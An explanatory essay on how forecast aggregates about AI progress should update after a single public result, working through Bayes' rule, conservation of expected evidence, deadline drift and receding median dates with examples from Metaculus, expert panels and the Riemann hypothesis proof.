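# How Aggregated AI Forecasts Should Respond to Single Public Results

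## What forecast aggregates are and what the dispute is about

A forecast aggregate is a single number or distribution that combines many people's forecasts on the same question. Forecasting websites, betting markets and survey panels all produce aggregates, and readers take them as a summary of informed opinion. Many now address questions about artificial intelligence, such as when AI systems will match human experts or whether a laboratory will reach a given test score this year.

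After a laboratory announces a striking result, an aggregate forecast may jump, move slowly for weeks or stay the same. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, had given a 10% chance that another of these problems would be solved before the end of the year. The proof settled that question, but people still disagree about how much it should also have changed forecasts of AI in general.

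A forecaster is calibrated if, at every level of probability, events happen about as often as forecast. About ten of a hundred events forecast at 10% should happen, so one of them happening does not show that its forecast was wrong. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues checked the calibration of Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus on about one million resolved questions. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes their finding that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. They also found systematic over- and underestimation in some highly consequential areas, so the overall result does not show how good the forecasts about AI are.

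### Platforms, markets and panels

On a forecasting platform, people enter probabilities directly and the website combines them. Metaculus, one of the best known, publishes a "community prediction", which is the median of its users' forecasts with newer forecasts given more weight. Combining forecasts is meant to help because people have different information and different biases, and the biases roughly cancel unless the whole group leans the same way. That may happen with AI news, since everyone reads it at the same time and could misjudge it in the same direction.

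In a prediction market, participants trade shares that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if an event happens. A trader who thinks the event is 30% likely expects to gain by buying at 19 cents, and such purchases push the price up. Observers therefore read the price as a probability. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. The price stood at 19% when news broke of an outbreak on a cruise ship, and later fell to 5%. The price changes alone don't show whether traders overreacted to the first reports or responded correctly as the outbreak failed to spread.

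An expert panel is a chosen group of people who answer the same questionnaire. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 339 experts, whose median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

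A panel's aggregate forecast can change only when the organisers survey the panel again, and it can change little even when many members revise their forecasts a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one repeated survey. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Over the same period, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

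### "By this date" and "when"

Some questions ask whether an event will happen by a deadline. They resolve yes or no, and the forecast is a single probability. Others ask when the event will happen, and the forecast is a probability distribution over dates. People often summarize that distribution by its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened.

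Both forms describe the same curve, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each date. Each deadline in a question corresponds to one point on that curve. LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, quoted in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, used the deadlines 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, likewise collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, analysts must then use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves, so the published curve partly reflects their choices.

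"When" questions often carry a condition that disappears in retelling. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying through gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the date at which the overall chance reaches 50% falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The multiplication is approximate, because the medians come from separate answers.)

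Both forms of forecast also move when nothing happens, even if the forecaster has made no mistake. In a comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a reader imagines someone who rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days. The probability that a zero will turn up is about 65% at the start, 41% after five days without one, and 10% after nine. If the forecast were instead for the date of the first zero, with no deadline, each failed roll would move the median date one day later.

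### Odds, likelihood ratios and scores

The arithmetic of changing one's mind is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1−p), so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the claim that AI will match experts at most tasks by 2030. A laboratory then announces a result that the forecaster thinks had a 60% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds go from 1:4 to 2:4, and the probability rises from 20% to 33%. Even an impressive result would leave the forecast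 at 20% if it was 90% likely either way, because its ratio would be 1.

The logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), is called the log-odds, and using it turns the multiplication into addition. In the example, the natural log-odds start at −1.39 and the evidence adds 0.69, which gives −0.69 after rounding, or 33% again. Equally strong evidence always adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the change in percentage points depends on the starting forecast. Doubling the odds raises a forecast of 50% to 67%, but raises a forecast of 1% to just under 2%. A large change of mind about an event that forecasters still think improbable can therefore look small on a chart in percentages.

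Researchers commonly judge forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 10% forecast of another Millennium problem being solved in 2026 scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and would have scored 0.01 if none had been solved that year. Averaged over many questions, perfect foresight scores 0, always answering 50% scores 0.25, and answering at random scores about 0.33, according to Mühlbacher and colleagues at Metaculus.

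Calibration alone is a weaker test than the Brier score, which also penalises uninformative forecasts. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, gives the example of a market that prices every team in every match at 50%. Half of all teams win, so the market is perfectly calibrated, but its prices don't help predict which team will win.

The Brier score also rewards honesty, which simpler rules may not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance expects to score 0.68 by reporting 80% and 0.80 by reporting 100%, so the rule encourages exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting 100%. A forecaster who wants a good Brier score therefore has no reason to overstate or understate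 a reaction to news.

### Settling a question and bearing on it

A public result is a dated, publicly announced AI achievement or measurement, such as a benchmark score, a competition medal or a proof. Rumours and executives' predictions do not count. The date lets researchers compare an aggregate before and after the announcement, although some people may know the news early. For example, Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado in the hours before she received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2025, according to Scientific American.

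Some results settle the question that people were forecasting. The probability then goes to 0% or 100%, whatever the earlier forecasts were, and people can only argue about the question's wording. Metaculus compares the terms under which a question resolves to a legal contract for this reason. An early success also settles the same question for every later deadline. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, in September 2026, that settled LEAP's question for 2027, 2030 and 2040.

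More often a result is only evidence about a broader target question, and how much it matters depends on its likelihood ratio. The Riemann proof settled whether another Millennium problem would be solved in 2026, but it is only evidence about AGI, which in LEAP's sense requires superior performance in every non-physical occupation, and a proof covers very little of that. Williams sets out two readings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, called the Riemann hypothesis the result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams raises the opposite possibility, that the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. People who hold these readings can agree on every fact about the proof but disagree about its likelihood ratio. They disagree about whether such a proof was much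 more probable in a world close to general AI than in one where AI excels at mathematics but still struggles with tasks such as planning a wedding, or about equally probable in both.

Forecasters can record this judgement beforehand. In a "conditional pair" on Metaculus, they give two probabilities for an event, one if a second event happens and one if it does not. The forecaster in the example above would enter 33% if the laboratory's result arrives and 12.5% if it does not, because the result is more likely to fail to arrive if the claim is false (70%) than if it is true (40%).

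### The dispute

One side holds that a good forecast already accounts for expected progress. On this view, an expected result should barely change the forecast, and months of drift in one direction show that forecasters could have updated sooner. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on a Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day. He wrote that if a stock did that for twenty days, somebody should notice and bet against it. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) shows similar drift in AGI forecasts. Nearly all the forecasters it tracks who revised their dates in 2025 moved them later, and all who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The post repeats the common maxim that people who reason by Bayes' rule should be unable to predict which way they will update.

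The other side holds that forecasts should change whenever evidence arrives, and that successive changes will often be in the same direction. The die forecast, for example, falls every day until a zero appears. Similarly, the odds that a sports team with a large but beatable lead will win usually rise until the game ends, and people don't consider this a mistake by the bookmakers.

These positions are closer than they sound, because both follow from Bayes' rule and from conservation of expected evidence, the requirement that today's probability equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. In the example, the forecaster saw a 36% chance of moving up to 33% and a 64% chance of moving down to 12.5%, which average to 20%. A good forecast can be more likely to move down than up, as this one was, as long as the rarer upward moves are large enough to balance the downward ones.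 It is also true that expected results carry little weight. If the forecaster had thought the laboratory's result 95% likely, its arrival could have raised the forecast from 20% to 21% at most (0.20 divided by 0.95).

One open question is how much forecasters had anticipated a result, which is harder to establish than it seems. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was close to the forecast level but came more than seven months before the deadline. An observer could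 therefore call the result expected based on its level alone, or call it a surprise and revise their forecast because it came so early.

The other open question is how aggregates behave, since an aggregate can drift even when each person in it reacts correctly. Alexander suggested that if many people forecast 80% and events then make 10% the right answer, a few newcomers entering 10% each day will pull the combined number down slowly. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looked for this pattern in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by testing whether a rise on one day predicted another rise on the next. In general, a rise predicted a slight fall, which the author attributed to noise in questions with few forecasts. The questions with the most forecasts showed weak momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 from one day to the next and none over two days. This is evidence against a large, general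 lag on the platform, but weaker evidence about the days after a major AI announcement, because a lag confined to those days could easily disappear in an average over a thousand questions.

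## What a forecast should already anticipate

People who call a result "priced in" mean that the forecast allowed for it before it happened. Probability theory gives this idea an exact form. Take a claim H, for example that AI will match experts at most tasks by 2030, and some evidence E that may arrive next year, such as a particular benchmark score. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without it, so

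P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

This is the law of total probability. The chance that H and E both hold equals the chance of E times the chance of H given E, written P(H|E). Rewriting both terms this way gives

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule will forecast P(H|E) if the evidence arrives and P(H|not E) if it doesn't. Their forecast today must therefore equal the average of these two, weighted by the chance of each outcome. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) named this rule, which statisticians call the law of total expectation.

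### What the rule forbids

If a piece of evidence would raise the forecast, its absence must lower it. Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake of counting both as support with an account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that accusers took a woman's fear in prison as proof of her guilt, and took a lack of fear as proof too, because they believed witches put on a show of innocence. A forecaster makes the same mistake by treating a laboratory's success as a sign that general AI is near and its failure as a sign that the laboratory is hiding a better model.

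The rule also limits how large a change a forecaster can expect. Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% probability but sees an even chance that their forecast will later be 30% or more. Even if the forecast drops to zero in the other case, the average is at least 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0% = 15%, so their forecast should already be 15% or more.

The chance that a forecast will ever reach x times its present value is at most 1/x. Someone at 1% should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. This limit covers all future times because the average of the possible future forecasts must equal the present one, even if the forecaster stops updating when the forecast first reaches the higher level.

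Falls have no matching limit. A forecast of 10% can have a 60% chance of halving to 5%, as long as it has a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. But falls are limited when a forecast is close to 100%, because the chance of being wrong is itself a small probability. A forecaster at 99.99% should expect at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

All this applies to probabilities but not to every number derived from them. The forecaster at 20% had a 36% chance of moving to 33% and a 64% chance of moving to 12.5%. The average probability stays at 20%, but the average log-odds fall from −1.39 to about −1.50. A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* proves that correct probabilities form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current one, and that log-odds usually do not. Median dates don't have this property either.

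### Being alarmed in advance

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied these limits to fears about AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had watched unworried people try a new model, find it impressive and become much more worried. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but rapid progress was foreseeable by then. Carlsmith argues that people who expect future AI to alarm them should already be alarmed, in proportion to how likely they think that is.

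His example is GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They will put the chance of "doom", an existential catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their forecast today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But before GPT-6 arrives, they may guess that a scary smart model would move them only to 20%, and so report 18%. If the model does turn out to be scary smart, they jump to 50%.

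The mistake could in principle cost them money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if doom happens, and somebody could still collect. They expect to value the ticket at $20 if GPT-6 is scary, so they agree today to sell it for $30 in that case. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary, they value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith found the same fault in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would have built the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together, these imply about an 8% chance of doom if such AI is built. He was therefore predicting that, if he faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel 92% sure that all would be well. He did not expect to feel that way, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

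In 2023 researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. After reading the paper, Carlsmith felt more inclined to think that people live in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to someone building such a simulation, so the paper should hardly have moved him. He blames his reaction on the difference between believing something in the abstract and seeing it.

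The argument assumes that the later reaction will be more accurate than the current estimate. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that their estimate of the risk of a crash will rise sharply once they board, but that gives them no reason to raise it beforehand. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have more data. A forecaster who thinks that polished demonstrations make people overrate AI could reasonably disagree, but would then have to discount their reaction both in advance and when it happens.

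The same arithmetic applies to people who wait for a particular authority. Suppose someone puts the probability of doom below 0.1% because no leading journal has published the case for it. They also think there is a 10% chance that one will in the coming years, which would raise their estimate above 1%. These beliefs are inconsistent, because that possibility alone contributes more than 10% × 1%, or 0.1%, to the probability they should give now.

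Even so, a careful person can expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%, although you will still expect to survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but disaster is unlikely can be in the same position. But the foreseeable rise is only two points, so a jump to 50% after seeing no sign would need another explanation.

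### Crowds that drift

Gregory Lewis's *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2022) quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had jumped to six years earlier. He wrote that a sane person's beliefs would follow a random walk. He also wondered whether a Metaculus prediction of its own forecast three years later might be saner than its current forecast.

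The last suggestion is a fair test, because forecasters who expect the average forecast to be higher in three years should raise it now. Demanding a random walk is stricter than the rule in Yudkowsky's essay, at least if the walk must be as likely to go up as down. His rule allows a high chance of weak evidence in one direction to balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. Lewis bases his reply on this point: today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts expected later, but most revisions can still go in the same direction.

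His example is the French presidential election of 2022. In January the Metaculus aggregate gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning. Suppose the next piece of news will move the forecast to 63% if it is good for him and to 54% if it is bad. The forecast is consistent if the chance r of good news satisfies

63r + 54(1 − r) = 60

which gives r = 2/3. The forecaster expects to move up, twice as often as down, and is right to stay at 60%. Bayes' rule produces these numbers if good news has a 70% chance of arriving when Macron is going to win and about a 62% chance when he is going to lose. The news says little about the result, and so moves the forecast little, but good news is common either way.

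Lewis thinks this lopsidedness is normal for any forecast away from 50%. If someone learned the answer at once, a 60% forecast would rise to 100% six times in ten and fall to zero four times in ten. Learning part of the answer usually moves the forecast part of the way, so the probability of the more likely outcome rises more often than it falls.

This explains a tendency better than an unbroken run. If the pieces of news in the Macron example are independent of each other given who wins, the chance of twenty good ones in a row is less than one in a thousand. A chart that falls nearly every day for three weeks, like the one that puzzled Scott Alexander, requires more lopsided evidence, which a deadline can supply.

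Hindsight makes drift look more common than it was. If Macron is going to win, the next piece of news has a 70% chance of raising the forecast from 60% to 63% and a 30% chance of lowering it to 54%, so the average forecast afterwards is 0.7 × 63% + 0.3 × 54% = 60.3%. If he is going to lose, the average is slightly below 60%. Forecasts of events that happened therefore rise on average, even if every forecast was perfect. People who look back at AI milestones tend to choose ones that AI has reached, so forecasters will seem to have been catching up.

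For a similar reason, having the crowd move towards your position is poor evidence that you are the better forecaster. Lewis imagines ten events that a well-calibrated crowd puts at 90% each and an overconfident person puts at 99%. Nine of them happen. Nine times out of ten the crowd moves towards the overconfident person, who nevertheless has the worse average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.090. (Lewis gives figures twice as large because his version of the score adds up both outcomes.)

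Crowds may still react too slowly. A slow crowd's forecast also drifts, probably more often than the forecast of a crowd that reacts correctly. If drift is twice as likely from a slow crowd, seeing it would raise a 30% suspicion that the crowd is slow to 46%. The factor of 2 is only illustrative, and it would be closer to 1 on a question with a deadline, where a correct forecast drifts too. Lewis would instead look at calibration over many questions. Someone who revises too slowly should become more underconfident with each revision of a question, but this pattern takes a long record to detect. For the same reason, tests for drift in Metaculus histories use many questions.

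People who notice a trend in their own beliefs are sometimes told to "just update all the way", meaning to jump to where the trend seems to lead. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a case where this would be wrong. Suppose someone believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers find a way to make it safe, and that they could find one at any time. This person should think catastrophe slightly more likely after each month without a solution, and less likely as soon as a convincing one appears. The steady rise is correct because researchers might still find a solution, and jumping to the end of the trend would ignore that chance.

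The post accepts that someone whose low forecast rests on a specific obstacle should move the whole way at once if a result removes it. Others will find it hard to tell when this applies, because people rarely share the full reasoning behind their forecasts. A comment on the post adds that the trend may already have gone too far. If acquaintances announce one after another that they now believe something, all relying on the same technical evidence, a listener who moves a little each time may count that evidence repeatedly. If so, the listener should move back. This is a risk after a famous AI result, when many people publish reactions to the same announcement.

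### Deadlines

The forecast for the ten-sided die starts at 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and falls to 61%, 57%, 52% and so on as long as no zero appears. The daily drop grows from about 4 points after the first roll to 10 after the last.

Nobody can expect to profit by betting on this decline. Suppose someone sells a contract for 65 cents that pays a dollar if a zero comes up. On the first roll, the seller has a 90% chance of gaining about 4 cents and a 10% chance of losing about 35, so the average profit is exactly zero before rounding. Before the last roll, the forecast can either fall 10 points or rise 90, and with the same probabilities the average change is again zero.

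Shares can behave like this too, which weakens the comparison with a stock that falls every day. In an example from the comments on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a company trading at $100 receives a takeover offer at $200 a share. The price jumps to about $170 and then rises slowly towards $200 as the completion date approaches. It rises slowly because the deal could collapse on any day and send the price back to $100, not because investors repeatedly underestimate the company.

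*Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022) explains how the passage of time should affect forecasts for different kinds of question. A forecast that something will happen by a certain date should fall as time passes without it happening. A forecast about an event on a fixed day, such as an election, should not change just because time has passed. A forecast that one thing will happen before another can rise or fall, depending on which is more likely to happen soon.

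For "by this date" questions the simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, meaning that the event is equally likely in each short period if it has not happened yet. A forecast p then becomes

1 − (1 − p)^f

where f is the fraction of the original time that remains. With half the time gone, a forecast of 10% should be about 5%, but a forecast of 90% should still be 68%. High forecasts lose most of their value near the end.

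This gives a rough check on Alexander's chart, which showed the chance that Kyiv would fall to Russian troops by the start of April 2022. Over eight days in March, starting with 26 days left, the forecast fell from roughly 40% to 14%. At a constant hazard rate, the passage of time alone would have lowered it only to about 30%. The other 16 points came from news of the Russian army's difficulties, a growing belief that the rate was low, or slow reaction to what people had learned in the first week of the war. So even when the direction of a drift is expected, its size can be informative.

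The hazard rate need not be constant. *Updating on the passage of time* considers whether India would have 200 nuclear warheads by the end of 2023, when it was thought to have 160 in 2021. India could not reach 200 without passing 161, 162 and so on, so it was very unlikely to get there early, and the forecast should have changed little when it didn't. Suppose a forecast is 5% at the start of the year. If nothing has happened by July, it should be about 2.5% if the rate is constant, but 4.4% if the rate grows with the square of the time elapsed. Many AI questions resemble the warhead question more than they resemble constant-rate events, because a system usually has to pass lower scores before it reaches the one the question asks about.

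Drift of this kind can be very slow. In an example from a comment on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a forecaster gives AI doom a 50% probability, spread evenly over the next ten years. The forecast falls by about 0.1 percentage points a week on average, and moves by more than a point in a single week only if the catastrophe happens.

### Dates that recede

When a forecast gives a date instead of a probability, the date moves later as time passes without the event. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough is 6.7% every year. The median date is then ten years away, because the chance of ten years without a breakthrough is 0.933^10, or about 50%. If nothing has happened after a year, the yearly chance is still 6.7%, so the median is still ten years away and the date has moved one year later. This can continue for decades even if the first forecast was right to give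 a 50% chance of a breakthrough within ten years.

The median date moves back faster if the forecaster does not know the yearly chance of a breakthrough. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. The median is then a little over eight years away. A year without a breakthrough had an 80% chance under the higher rate and a 98% chance under the lower one, so after such a year the weight on the higher rate falls from 50% to 45%. The median is now almost ten years away, counting from the end of that year, which is about two and a half years later than the original date.

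*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) provides a general method for estimating an unknown rate from past occurrences. If something has not happened in n years, the method adds one notional success to keep the estimate above zero, and the chance that it will happen in the next m years is m/(m + n). That chance is 50% when m equals n, so the median wait is another 30 years after 30 years without the event, and another 31 after 31. The median date therefore moves two years later with each year that passes without the event.

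Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a framework by Tom Davidson that treats each calendar year as one attempt to build AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. Each year without AGI lowers the estimate of that chance. Some forecasters use such a model as a starting point when they know little else. It treats a year without AGI the same whether AI improved a great deal or stood still.

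If a forecaster has more definite expectations about when an event will happen, the median date moves back more slowly as time passes, at least at first. For a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, reaching 2030 without the event moves the median by less than four months. An unchanged median can therefore mean that news pointing to an earlier date offset the effect of waiting, or only that the forecaster had not expected the event yet. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, gave 2027 as his median for AGI from late 2022 until January 2025. With a constant hazard rate, his median would have moved back by about two years over that period. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly citing a benchmark-based argument, so he at least did not present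 the change as an effect of waiting.

The passage of time without AGI can move a forecast's median date later but never earlier, so shifts in the two directions are not equally strong evidence of a change in view. In 2025, forecasters moved their dates to later years, and time alone could explain a delay of up to a year. In the first months of 2026, they moved their dates earlier, so they must have learned something or decided that their previous forecasts were wrong.

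### When silence is evidence

A day without a zero counts as evidence because everyone would have seen a zero if there had been one. Yudkowsky treats "absence of evidence is evidence of absence" as a special case of conservation of expected evidence. His example is the claim that a lack of sabotage was evidence of a secret Japanese-American organisation of saboteurs. Anyone who believed this would have had to treat sabotage as evidence against the organisation.

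Laboratories often announce successes and say nothing about failures, so forecasters have to judge what a laboratory's silence means. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, points out that the alternative to observing a success is not observing one, which is different from observing a failure. An announcement can be convincing even if the laboratory would never have announced a failure, but then each period without an announcement has to lower the forecast probability of success slightly.

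How much silence should lower a forecast depends on how likely an announcement would have been if the claim were true. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to the claim that a laboratory's model has passed a difficult test, and that the laboratory never publishes failures. If a success had an 80% chance of being published within a month, a silent month lowers the forecast to 17%. If that chance was only 20%, the forecast falls to 44%. If the laboratory always keeps its results secret until a fixed date, silence before that date should not change the forecast. A market on whether AI would win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, fell before the announcement. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on when traders should have expected an announcement.

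Selective publication also affects how to read published results. Demski advises estimating how impressive the evidence would look given the selection, then updating on the difference between that estimate and the actual evidence. A company that shows only its best examples will always have good ones, so the forecast should go down if they are good but worse than the forecaster expected from such a selection.

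### What "already anticipated" can mean for AI progress

A forecast anticipates a result only to the extent that it gave the result a high probability. As Lewis notes, people should still update on evidence they expected to see unless they were certain of seeing it. Someone who calls an AI result "already anticipated" is therefore claiming both that the forecaster thought it likely by that date and that their forecast on the target question took this into account. For the person in the GPT-6 example, the first claim could be true and the second false. They gave a scary model an 80% chance in advance. If their forecast had reflected this, it would have risen only from 42% to 50% when the model arrived, instead of from 18% to 50%.

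A large move after an expected result can also correct an old mistake. Conservation of expected evidence describes people whose present forecast already averages over their possible later ones, but many forecasts are much rougher. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They answer one in 10^50 and, a moment later, one in 10^40. By the 1/x limit, such a rise had at most one chance in ten billion, but the person had simply improvised both numbers. He advises people in this position to say "oops" and go straight to the better estimate. A forecaster who moves only part of the way to look consistent keeps some of the original error.

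Small changes to a forecast can add up to a large one. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim about general AI 20%, and expects ten results over the next two years, each with 90% probability and independently of the others. No single result would be a surprise, but the chance that all ten arrive is only 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the claim would guarantee every one of them, their arrival should raise the forecast from 20% to 57%. A forecaster who stays at 20% because each result was expected would end up 37 percentage points too low.

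## How far one result should move a forecast

Few people can directly judge the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. For example, it is hard to say how likely this year's benchmark score would have been, assuming that AI will match experts at most tasks by 2030. It is easier to start from hypotheses about the pace of AI progress, because the pace affects both the result and the answer to the target question.

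### A worked case

Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses, "fast" and "slow" progress, and thinks they are equally likely. The target question has a 60% chance of resolving yes if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. The forecast is the average of the two:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

A laboratory then tests a new model. The forecaster had given it an 80% chance of a high score if progress is fast and a 40% chance if progress is slow. If the model gets the high score, the forecaster first multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave the result:

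fast: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

slow: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

These add up to 0.60, which is the overall chance the forecaster had given the high score. Dividing each number by 0.60 gives the new weights, two thirds for fast and one third for slow. The new forecast is the average with these weights:

2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 20% = 46.7%

If the model misses the high score, the same calculation with 20% and 60% as the chances of a miss gives the fast scenario a weight of one quarter, and the forecast drops to 30%.

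A more impressive result might have a 10% chance of occurring if progress is fast and only a 1% chance if it is slow. The table compares the two results.

| Result | Outcome | Chance beforehand | Weight on "fast" afterwards | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected (80% if fast, 40% if slow) | arrives | 60% | 67% | 47% |
| Expected (80% if fast, 40% if slow) | fails to arrive | 40% | 25% | 30% |
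| Surprising (10% if fast, 1% if slow) | arrives | 5.5% | 91% | 56% |
| Surprising (10% if fast, 1% if slow) | fails to arrive | 94.5% | 48% | 39% |

For each result, the two possible forecasts average to 40% when weighted by their chances, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

### What determines the size of the change

The expected result raises the forecast by 7 points if it arrives. If it doesn't, which is rarely reported, the forecast falls by 10. The difference grows as the forecaster becomes more confident of success. With probabilities of 95% and 85%, a success would raise the forecast only to 41%, but a failure would still lower it to 30%.

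Such a failure lowers confidence in a hypothesis without refuting it. *Update Yourself Incrementally* gives the example of a coin that supposedly lands heads 95% of the time. Anyone who believes this should expect one tail in twenty throws, and should become slightly less confident when a tail comes up. The fast hypothesis likewise drops from 50% to 25% after the missed score, and one later success of the same kind would bring it back to 40%.

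A rare result can still be weak evidence. If the impressive result had a 10% chance under fast progress and an 8% chance under slow progress, it would raise the forecast of fast progress only from 40% to about 45%.

A result that strongly favors one hypothesis can have a much smaller effect on the target question. The surprising result was ten times as likely under fast progress as under slow, but it only about doubles the odds of a yes, because the answer could be yes or no under either hypothesis. The forecast must also stay between 20% and 60%, the probabilities of a yes under slow and fast progress. Even if the result had been impossible under slow progress, so that the forecaster was certain progress is fast, the forecast would be 60%.

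This cap holds only if the result matters solely for what it shows about the pace of progress. If the forecaster chose 60% because AI systems might be unable to manage projects lasting months, and the laboratory's model then manages one, the forecaster should raise both the 60% and the weight on fast progress.

People can also agree on every probability in the table and still react very differently without anyone making a mistake. If someone starts out giving fast progress a 90% chance, the surprising result raises their forecast by 4 points, from 56% to 60%. If they start out giving it a 10% chance, the same result raises their forecast by 17 points, from 24% to 41%.

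Real forecasts involve more than two hypotheses, but the steps are the same. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend is in effect using one hypothesis for every possible rate of progress. The probabilities are more credible if the forecaster writes them down before the result is known, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano did with his planned update on the Mathematical Olympiad.

### The case against learning from dramatic events

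Scott Alexander has argued that people learn far too much from single dramatic events. His main example is whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak. Suppose someone is evenly split between two theories, one that gives a 33% chance per decade of a pandemic from a laboratory leak and one that gives 10%. Their forecast for the next decade is then about 21%. If they learn that COVID came from a laboratory, their probability for the first theory rises to about 76%, and their forecast rises to about 27.5%. If they learn that it did not, their forecast falls to about 20%.

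The calculation has the same form as the one for fast and slow progress. A leak is 3.3 times as likely under the first theory, but the forecast moves by only about 6 points because the two theories are not far apart and this person already took leaks seriously. Alexander concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virology research at a risk of 27.5% per decade should probably ban it at 20% too, so whether COVID came from a lab leak hardly matters for that policy.

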